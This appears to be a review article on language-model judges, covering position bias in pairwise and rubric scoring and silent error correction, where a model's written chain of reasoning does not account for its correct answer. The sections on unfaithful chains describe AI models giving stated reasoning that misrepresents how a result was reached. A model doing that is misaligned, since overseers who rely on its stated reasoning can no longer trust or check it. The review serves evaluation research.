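# Position bias and silent error correction in language-model evaluators of reasoning steps

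## Model judges, stated reasoning and two ways they can mislead

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now also use these models to assess text, for example by having them pick the better of two answers or mark each step of a written solution right or wrong. Two findings bear on how reliable these models are as judges. The first is position bias, which means that a model may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, the text the model receives. The second is silent error correction, in which a model writes down a mistake while working towards an answer but still reaches the right answer, without ever mentioning a correction.

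### Judges

A judge is a language model used to decide which answer is better, or how good an answer is. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic case for the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade.

In pairwise judging, the model receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer. Either prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics problems that the judge might otherwise get wrong.

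Both formats have drawbacks. Comparing every pair of *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so ten systems need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs only one verdict per answer, but a score may miss a small difference between two answers. Zheng and colleagues also expect scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model is replaced. A judge that uses only a limited set of values will often give two answers the same score, whereas a pairwise prompt almost always yields a preference, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out. That preference is useful if it reflects quality, but when two answers are about equally good, something else may decide it, most obviously the order of the answers.

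The format usually depends on the task. Developers who collect preferences to shape a model's behaviour mostly use pairs. Pointwise scores suit tasks that need an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of grading one student's solution against a rubric, with partial credit when steps are missing. Judges also evaluate other systems as they work. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pointwise judge that checks each step of an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. A bad verdict in this setting can let a wrong action through.

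### Stated chains and step graders

Many models write out their working before they answer. This text is the stated chain, which most papers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, computes 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. Some models write a chain only when the prompt asks them to think step by step. Developers have trained others, often called reasoning models, to write a long chain and then a separate answer.

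Models often answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning steps. The steps also seem to show how the model reached its answer, but they do so only if they are faithful, meaning that they correctly report what produced the answer. (Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions.) A chain of steps can be fluent, orderly and even free of mistakes without being faithful, because the model might reach its answer some other way and then write a plausible derivation. The same standard applies to the reasons a model judge gives for its verdict.

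A step grader is a model that marks individual steps of a reasoning chain as right or wrong. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) uses the simplest kind, a general-purpose model prompted to rate each step as sound or unsound. A model trained specifically to grade steps is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model grades only the final answer.

People use step graders to check a solution before relying on it, to audit how well a model reasons across thousands of problems, and to choose among a model's several attempts at the same problem. To choose, the grader marks the steps of each attempt, and the system keeps the attempt with the best marks.

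The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's developers adjust it so that its outputs earn more of some numerical reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out the difference that grading by steps makes. If *x* is the problem and *y* the whole response, an outcome reward is a single number *R*(*x*, *y*) that arrives at the end. With *K* steps, a step grader supplies *K* numbers instead, and the training maximises the expected value of

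*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ,

where the reward for each step depends on the problem and on everything written up to the end of that step. The case for the extra trouble is that models can reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning, and an outcome reward pays in full for that.

Developers use different standards for what counts as a "right" step. Some label steps by correctness, usually with human annotators. Others, to save money, label a step by its value, which they estimate by letting a model continue from that step many times and recording how often it reaches the correct answer. Pan and colleagues note that such a continuation may reach the answer by an invalid route. A false step will therefore get a good label if models usually recover from it. A grader trained on these labels would be poor at finding silent corrections, since it would have learned to rate such errors as good steps.

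### Three meanings of "position"

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the order of presentation, regardless of its quality. Suppose a judge reads answer A and then answer B, and prefers A. If the judge prefers B when only the order is reversed, this change of verdict is called a flip. Over many pairs judged in both orders, the verdicts may also show a lean towards the first or last position, measured as a surplus or shortage of wins for whichever answer came first.

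A single verdict that flips when the order changes is weak evidence of position bias, because a model may give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next. *Judging the Judges* (2024) repeats prompts without changing the order to distinguish the effect of position from this random variation.

A pointwise judge sees only one candidate, so candidate order cannot bias it, but the order of options in its rubric may. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, observe that a rubric that defines each score from 1 to 5 is in effect a multiple-choice question, and a judge might favour the option at the top or bottom of the list. Option order also affects models that answer questions. The order of terms within a question is a similar case. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ask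 models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", after removing pairs for which the same answer to both could be true. A model that answers yes both times contradicts itself, even though no judge or rival candidate is involved.

Papers on step graders use "position" differently, to mean how early or late a step comes in its chain. Murugaboopathy and colleagues put every step on a scale from 0 to 1 and ask whether the grader's error, its mark minus the expert's, rises or falls along that scale. A grader that becomes too strict towards the end of a solution, for example, has a place effect. The usual check for position bias, swapping the order of two answers, doesn't work here because the last step of a proof depends on earlier steps and can't go first. A place effect may also have a cause other than place itself, since late steps rest on more text and may be harder to grade.

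### Silent error correction and the replay test

In a version of the triangle example with one number changed, the legs are 5 and 12, the chain gives the hypotenuse as 16, the next step is to add the three sides, and the answer is 30. Following these steps as written gives 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. The answer of 30 is correct but requires a hypotenuse of 13, so the 13, or perhaps the 30 itself, came from somewhere the text does not show.

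This is an illustration, not a real transcript. It adapts an example from Barez and colleagues. In their version, a later sentence gives the hypotenuse as 13 without mentioning the earlier 16.

A general test for silent correction is to follow the written steps literally, keeping each written result until the text explicitly retracts it. If this leads to a different answer from the model's correct one, and the text mentions no correction, the correction was silent. The test also covers the Barez version, because a 13 that appears without explanation does not retract the earlier 16.

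Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, provide a formal counterpart. They treat a solution as a graph in which each value comes from earlier values by some operation. Write *f* for the operation, *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ for the inputs as the model wrote them, *ŝ* for the value it wrote and *s* for the true value. A restoration error is then a case where

*ŝ* = *s*, but *f*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₖ) ≠ *ŝ*.

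The perimeter of 30 fits the definition because it is the true value but does not follow from 5 + 12 + 16. The 16 is a local error in their scheme, since its inputs were right but the operation on them went wrong. An answer of 33 would have been a propagation error, because the addition would have been correct but one of its inputs wrong. These definitions compare only values and operations. When Arcuschin and colleagues adopt the term, they add a condition about whether the text admits to a mistake.

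Other papers use different names for much the same behaviour. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls it hidden self-correction and looks for it at the boundary between the chain and the answer. In the paper's worked example, the researchers insert the error 3 + 4 = 6 into a chain. The chain ends at $20, but the answer below it is $18, which is correct. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) uses the term silent bypass for cases where a model continues with the correct reasoning as though the error were not there.

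An open correction shows the reader both the mistake and its repair. The chain gives 16, then continues with something like "wait, the square root of 169 is 13", and adds up to 30. The replay also gives 30, because the written steps now use 13 instead of 16.

A case falls between the two when the model writes 16, recalculates the square root, gets 13 and continues without mentioning the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, count this as a faithful recovery because the new calculation supports what follows. Under the replay test, the correction is silent. Their choice has some merit because the reader can see where the 13 came from, but their rates of unfaithful recovery leave out cases that a stricter definition would include. Jia and Mu warn that whether a correction is classified as silent or open also depends on the instructions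 given to the person or model classifying it.

Some errors need no correction because no later step uses them. For example, the chain might include the false claim that the angles of a triangle add up to 190 degrees, but then find the perimeter correctly. The replay would still give 30. Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish such unused steps from unfaithful ones, and Yee and colleagues discard inserted errors that don't affect the answer.

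Slips of notation are harder to separate, because a strict replay catches them. In one chain printed by Arcuschin and colleagues, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. The model calls the number in the basket *y* and writes *y* = 2 × *y*, which holds only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it writes *y* = 2 × 70 = 140 and goes on to the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues present this as a restoration error, and it strictly meets the test for one. But the sentence just before the equation states the relation correctly in words, and the later step shows its working, so the error looks more like a wrong symbol than a misunderstanding of the problem. The triangle example can't be explained this way, because nothing in its text leads to 13.

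The word "correction" suggests that the model detected a mistake and repaired it, which the replay test can't establish. The model might instead have recalled the answer from its training data, or worked it out from the question while ignoring its own reasoning chain, and the output would look the same. The test establishes only that the written steps, taken literally, do not account for the answer.

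### Why the two subjects meet

In both cases the text can omit what determined the result. A judge may praise the clarity of answer A when the order of presentation determined the verdict, and a chain may state 16 when the answer depended on 13. Careful reading exposes the second problem, at least in a chain as short as the triangle's, but not the first, because the judge's stated reasons may be good reasons for preferring A.

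Reasoning chains are long and numerous, and human experts are expensive, so researchers usually use another language model to look for errors in the chains. Arcuschin and colleagues use one to decide which steps contain a silently corrected mistake, and Jia and Mu use one to sort silent from open corrections. Any count of silent corrections made this way depends on the grader, including any position bias it has.

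## Experiments that swap the order of two answers

The basic test for position bias shows a judge the same two answers in both orders and compares the verdicts.

### Flips, lean and repeat variation

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes with the order. The lean is

|*P*(first) − 0.5|,

where *P*(first) is the share of all verdicts, counting both orders, that go to the first-shown answer.

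Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts, and never declares a tie but flips on 20 pairs. On each of the 80 stable pairs, the preferred answer wins once in each position, so each position gets 80 wins. On each flipped pair, the same position wins both times. If the first-shown answer wins on 10 flipped pairs and the second-shown answer wins on the other 10, each position gets another 20 wins, so *P*(first) is 100/200 and the lean is 0. If the first-shown answer wins on all 20, *P*(first) is 120/200 and the lean is 0.1.

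The flip rate is 20% either way, so the lean can be near zero even when many pairs flip. In general, if *F*₁ pairs out of *N* flip towards the first place and *F*₂ towards the second, the lean is |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / 2*N*, which can't exceed half the flip rate. When the lean is low, the flips largely cancel in an average over thousands of verdicts in mixed order, but a single verdict may still depend on which answer came first.

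A judge that prefers neither place can still have a nonzero lean if ties count in the total but not as a win for either place. If such a judge declares ties in 10% of its verdicts, its *P*(first) is 0.45 and its lean is 0.05.

Some flips come from repeat variation, which means that a judge's verdict changes when the identical prompt is run again. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* in either order, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. A swap test would therefore record flips on 18% of such pairs even though order had no effect.

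Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, offer a simple model that separates quality from order. Let *θ* stand for how strongly quality favours A over B on a given pair, and *β* for the judge's pull towards the first place. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge prefers A are

2*θ* + 2*β* when A comes first, and 2*θ* − 2*β* when B comes first.

The sum of the two values divided by four is *θ*, and their difference divided by four is *β*. With only one order, an experimenter learns *θ* + *β* but can't tell how much of it comes from the answer's strength and how much from its position. In this model, swapping the order changes the likelier verdict only if *β* is larger in size than *θ*, so the same position bias can flip the verdict on many close pairs and hardly any lopsided ones.

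### The early studies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges for position bias on intentionally hard pairs of answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice so that the two answers would be similar. Only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders more than 60% of the time.

In the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, they showed that they could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by manipulating the order of the answers.

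*Judging the Judges* extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. Repeating the prompts showed that chance variation could not explain the bias. The quality gap between the answers had a large effect, with judges less consistent when the gap was small, while prompt length had little effect. The model with *θ* and *β* predicts this pattern. A flip rate therefore depends as much on the pairs tested as on the judge, and a developer can make almost any judge look consistent by testing it on answers that differ widely in quality.

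### Leans and flips in 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, the broadest recent comparison, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. All ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The researchers measured lean on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with 2,391 expert comparisons between answers. The table gives the lean for ten of the judges, along with Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the human verdicts (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

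| Judge | Lean on MT-Bench | Agreement with humans (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.511 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.457 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 |

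Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models have systematically less position bias than small, cheap ones. Their figures support this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, has a lower lean than GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini's lean is lower still. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from the same family, are near opposite ends of the table. A low lean also doesn't imply good judgment. GPT-5.4-mini agrees with the human experts less than any other judge, while DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-highest agreement and the third-highest lean.

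The smaller differences in the table probably don't mean much. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported lean of 0.057 and a flip rate of 7.7% on the same benchmark. Without ties, a lean of 0.057 requires a flip rate of at least 11.4%, so the two figures can't both describe the same set of tie-free verdicts. Ties could explain the mismatch, or the two figures could come from different runs. Qwen 3 8B's lean of 0.192 is harder to explain by ties alone, because they would have to make up 38% of its verdicts.

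Norman and colleagues also measured flips for 16 of the judges on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs labeled by which answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-Bench rate.

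This result is compatible with the finding on quality gaps. A correct answer and a wrong one are far apart in quality, but that gap can make a judge's verdict more stable only if the judge can detect it. The two models whose flip rates fell also agreed best with the JudgeBench labels, with κ above 0.84, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had κ of about 0.3. For a judge that can't work out which solution is right, the pair is in effect a tie, so the order of the answers can determine the verdict.

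A low flip rate on chat answers is weak evidence of how the same judge will behave on hard mathematics, where its user may be least able to check the verdict.

### The same judge on another task

Zhang and colleagues found far larger position bias in one of the models that had seemed moderately biased on MT-Bench. They drew 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three judges compared every pair in both orders at temperature 0, with ties allowed.

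Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 of the 1,000 pairs when the order of the two summaries was swapped. It chose the second-shown summary both times on 794 pairs and the first-shown summary both times on one. On the other 113, it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, choosing the second-shown summary both times on 273 and the first-shown on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs, choosing the second-shown summary both times on 68 and the first-shown on 38.

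Their estimates of *β* can be converted into odds that a model prefers the second-shown summary when the pair is evenly matched, leaving ties aside. These odds are about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (*β* = −2.35), about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini (−0.57), and about 5 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11), though the uncertainty around the DeepSeek estimate includes zero.

Counting only the pairs on which the model chose the same position in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias on the summaries is about 0.4, roughly ten times the 0.041 that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's is about 0.12, compared with 0.047 on MT-Bench. This may be partly because competing summaries of one article resemble each other more than chat answers do. But the human ratings in SummEval don't suggest that a thousand pairs were tied. Only about 15% of the individual human judgments were ties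 after Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings to preferences, although their conversion counted any difference in a rater's average scores as a preference, however slight.

The two teams also worded their prompts differently, which could have affected the results. A result this extreme, from one prompt on one dataset, needs repeating before anyone treats it as a fixed trait of the model. The comparison does show that no single figure describes a model's bias across tasks.

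### Running the identical prompt again

Two studies from 2026 measure repeat variation, though each calls it a flip rate and they calculate it differently.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature 0 and measured the share of all pairs of runs that disagreed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the share of runs that differed from the majority verdict. If ten runs split nine to one, the first method gives 20%, because nine of the 45 pairs disagree, and the second gives 10%. The first is the better baseline for a swap test, because a swap test also compares one run with another.

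On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Ayyagari compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.9% of pairs of runs disagreed. One in eight comparisons changed between runs, and on those about 40% of the pairs disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was only 0.13%. The highest rate was 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari suspects that the disagreements come from the cloud service that runs the models, where rounding can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing, but did not isolate the cause.

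These rates are too low to account for the larger order effects. They also show that a judge can be consistent across repeats and still have position bias. Qwen 3 8B, which has the highest lean in the table, also had the highest repeat reliability of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. A judge that always picked the first-shown answer would score 1.

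The main experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* always put the reference answer first, so it can't measure position bias. A small pilot swapped the order, using 80 Arena-Hard prompts and answers from two Gemini models of different strength. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, repeat variation was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in every run in both orders. The overall winner also stayed the same throughout with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Ayyagari concludes that the pilot rules out position bias on this pair of models.

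The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of order on individual verdicts. Equal repeat variation in the two orders shows that the judge was about as noisy in each, but it could still have given different verdicts. The constant overall winner shows only that any effect of order was too small to change the overall result. If one model won 60 of the 80 prompts when its answer came first and 50 when it came second, it would win overall both times, but at least ten verdicts would have changed. Ayyagari warns that a clear difference in quality could mask an effect on closer pairs.

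*The Coin Flip Judge?* does not separate the effect of answer order from variation between repeated runs. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the more random temperature setting of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one, and on one question 56% did. The test was demanding because the answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so a perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first answer shown would split its verdicts about evenly between the two. The 13.6% may therefore include an effect of order as well as variation between repeats.

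Yagubyan also reports that the first-presented answer won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, a result unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.024). The paper uses the label A both for the first-presented answer and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, which is hard to reconcile with a random order. The figure is weak evidence of position bias because, as Yagubyan acknowledges, the judge may partly have been favouring its own model's answers.

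### Does written reasoning reduce the bias?

Many judges can reason in writing before they give a verdict, which might weaken the effect of order by giving them a chance to examine both answers. Three studies from 2025 seem to have conflicting results on whether it does.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable evidence in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small model whose built-in reasoning can be switched on or off, and kept the prompt content the same in both modes. On 1,000 items sampled from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. The flip rate therefore fell by nearly half, from about 17% to 9%.

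The gain was uneven across categories. Consistency on ordinary chat stayed at 95.25%. It rose from 72.8% to 80.0% on hard chat questions and from 88.9% to 93.4% on safety questions. On reasoning questions it rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the average improvement. The judge's accuracy on reasoning questions also rose, from 77% to 96%. A judge that picks the right answer in both orders can't flip, so much of the improvement may simply come from solving the problems. Jayarao and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, so some of the flips in both conditions will also come from variation between repeated runs.

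Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models consistently favour the last option when judging human preferences. They placed the better answer first or last and compared the judge's accuracy. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without reasoning training.

| Preference dataset | DeepSeek-V3, better answer first | DeepSeek-V3, better answer last | DeepSeek-R1, better answer first | DeepSeek-R1, better answer last |
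|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Orca-DPO | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Py-DPO | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Truthy-DPO | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, is more accurate on all four datasets when the better answer comes last, as the paper reports. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason, is also more accurate in that order, but its accuracy differs between the two positions by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.11 for DeepSeek-R1. If the same pairs appear in both orders, half of each difference is the model's lean toward the last answer, or about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. On this reading, the DeepSeek figures agree with the Qwen result.

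In the paper's other pair of related models, the effect of order shrank but changed direction. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.90 with the better answer first and 0.65 with it last, while the reasoning model made from it scored 0.61 and 0.72. A user who expected the reasoning model to favor the first answer, as Llama did, would have been wrong.

Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat later text as a conclusion because their training examples put reasoning before the answer. To test this, they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two options, and the DeepSeek judges' preference for the later one grew. Words with no bearing on quality can therefore strengthen an order effect, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning training created the effect, since DeepSeek-V3 behaves similarly. The researchers attribute this similarity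 to training data shared within the DeepSeek family.

Order had less influence on factual questions, where the judge chose from ten options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in mathematics was 0.97 in the ordinary order and 0.96 with the correct option last. DeepSeek-V3 had strongly favoured the last place on preference pairs, but here it scored higher with the correct option first (0.62) than last (0.50).

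In the third study, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined a different kind of reasoning. They prompted GPT-4o and three smaller models either to explain briefly before giving a verdict or to give the verdict at once. They looked at both the verdict and the probability the model assigned to each possible verdict. They report that the brief explanations made severe position bias more common.

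A likely reason is that an explanation commits the judge to one side. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the judge's probabilities were always less spread out after an explanation. For GPT-4o choosing between two MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation of the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.114 to 0.012.

Suppose that without an explanation a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average of 0.575 still favours A. Now suppose that after an explanation the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The average is then 0.50, which no longer shows which answer the judge found better. The verdict flips in both cases, so a study that counts only final verdicts would miss the difference.

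Explanations raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in choosing between two answers on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, with its probabilities averaged over the two orders. They slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same benchmark. A judge can thus become more accurate overall while its remaining order effects become more extreme.

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they tested and measured different things. The Qwen and DeepSeek studies tested models trained to reason at length. In both, the reasoning model was less sensitive to answer order than its non-reasoning counterpart, most clearly on questions with a checkable answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi studied short explanations from models not trained to reason at length, and measured how extreme the order effect was. The evidence fits the view that reasoning helps when it lets a judge work out which answer is right. It gives much less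 reason to expect reasoning to help when the answers differ mainly in style.

The large comparison of 21 judges doesn't show how much newer models lean when their built-in reasoning is on. Norman and colleagues had predicted leans below 0.05 for three models with built-in reasoning. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had leans of 0.083 and 0.094. But the researchers had turned off the built-in reasoning of all three models, and of four other judges, to keep conditions comparable and to leave space for the verdict.

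### Order inside a rubric

Pointwise judging, which scores each answer separately, avoids the effect of candidate order, but its results can still vary between runs. When Ayyagari had judges score MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10 this way, which of two models scored higher on an item changed between runs in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges' average scores for the same answers also differed, ranging from 7.64 to 9.58.

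Xu and colleagues found that judges also favour scores at particular places in the rubric's list. An experiment can test for this by keeping the answer and the score definitions fixed and rearranging the list. With five scores, five rotated versions put every score in every place once. A judge unaffected by the order would give the same score under all five, apart from the variation that occurs when the same prompt is repeated.

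Even a weak bias toward the first score listed can matter. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 5, and a judge picks the first score listed 10% of the time regardless of the answer and otherwise marks correctly. If the scores are listed from 1 to 5, the average mark is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. If they are listed from 5 to 1, it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1, which is 0.4 higher. For comparison, the average gap between the scores of the two competing answers in Yagubyan's experiment was 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

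Whether this does harm depends on how people use the marks. In the invented example, the 10% pull is the same for every answer, so the ranking stays the same and only the absolute marks change. That would still matter for a pass mark or for partial credit on a student's proof. If the pull is stronger when the judge is unsure, as the results on close pairs suggest it might be, it will distort rankings too, because some answers are harder to mark than others. Repeating the same prompt won't expose the problem, because the list stays in the same order each time.

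Rubrics with several criteria add another source of order effects. When a judge marks an answer's coherence, fluency and relevance in a single response, it generates each mark with the earlier ones already in its context. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that earlier marks can anchor later ones. An answer's relevance mark may then depend on whether the judge has just marked its fluency, even when the definition of relevance stays the same.

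## Methods that correct a judge for order

### Judging twice and counting a flip as a tie

The simplest remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used in 2023, is to run the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on ten questions. On six of them it prefers the same answer in either order, X's on four and Y's on two. On the other four it always picks the first answer shown. If X always comes first, X wins 8 to 2. If Y always comes first, Y wins 6 to 4. Judging each pair in both orders gives X four wins, Y two wins and four ties, so the judge's preference for the first answer no longer helps either model. This takes twice as many calls to the judge and leaves four of the ten pairs without a verdict, even though one answer may well have been better in each.

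A more biased judge loses far more decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 of 1,000 pairs of summaries, so at most 92 decisions would remain.

Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *WARP* to compare ways of choosing documents for a system that summarises public opinion from sources such as hotel reviews. When each summary drew on five documents, the tie rate ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for Amazon Nova Pro. Thakur and colleagues read a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias. But two summaries of the same reviews may be about equally good. The rates may also include ties that a judge declared outright, so 46% is an upper limit on Claude Sonnet 4's flip rate in this test.

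With so many ties, the win rate also depends heavily on whether ties are counted. By majority vote of the five judges, summaries from one selection method won 51 comparisons with the standard method, lost 8 and tied 97. The 51 wins are 86% of the decided comparisons but only 33% of all comparisons.

Nor does a tie made from a flip mean that the judge found the answers equal. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), 905 of the 929 ties in a Qwen judge's combined votes at temperature 0 came from repeated choices of the first-shown answer. (That answer always carried the label A, so the judge may have favoured the letter and not the place.)

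Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, address order effects with a procedure they call order folding. They gave four models 200 small groups of research papers and asked them to propose an experiment for each group, including the result that would prove the proposal wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. A pair is order-stable if the same proposal wins both times, and order-sensitive if the winner changes or either verdict is a tie. Only the 950 order-stable pairs counted towards the ranking, and the researchers reported the other 250 separately.

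GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Counting the 250 order-sensitive pairs as ties left this ranking unchanged. The top two models stayed above the bottom two however winners were assigned to those pairs, though the order within each half could change.

Order-sensitive pairs were more common when the two models were similar. They made up 72 of the 200 comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 16 of the 200 between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 won 70% of its order-stable comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 45% of all 200 comparisons with it. A ranking that dropped the order-sensitive pairs without reporting them would make two similar models look further apart than they are.

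### Adding an order term to a Bradley–Terry model

A statistical model can use the flipped pairs instead of setting them aside. The Bradley–Terry model gives every candidate a score and predicts each comparison from the difference between two scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version with a term for order over plain win rates. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, write it for a single judge as

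log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *a* × *b*.

Here *p* is the probability that the judge prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j*, and *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their scores. *a* is 1 when *i* comes first and −1 when it comes second. The order term *b* plays the same role as *β* in the earlier model. However, the candidates are now usually whole systems, and the fit pools all the judge's comparisons among them.

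Suppose system A beats system B in 95 of 100 comparisons when its answers come first and in 27 of 100 when they come second. A's log-odds of winning are 2.94 and −0.99. Half their sum, 0.97, is the difference in scores, and half their difference, 1.97, is the order term. With the order term removed, the score difference gives A a 73% chance of winning.

Simply averaging the two win rates gives 61%. The average is too low because the judge's pull towards the first place dominates both rates, leaving quality less room to change them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for close pairs, averaging shrinks a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by a factor of about

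1 − *D*²,

where *D* is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its rate of choosing the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so it seems only 36% as sensitive to quality as it is. Across 15 real judges, the observed shrinkage closely followed this formula.

A developer who drops judges that seem insensitive to quality may be dropping some that mainly have a strong position bias. On four datasets, adding order terms reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in line with human votes. But it can't recover a preference that never shows in the judge's verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer more than 99% of the time in one dataset, and its estimated sensitivity on held-out prompts was zero even with the order term included.

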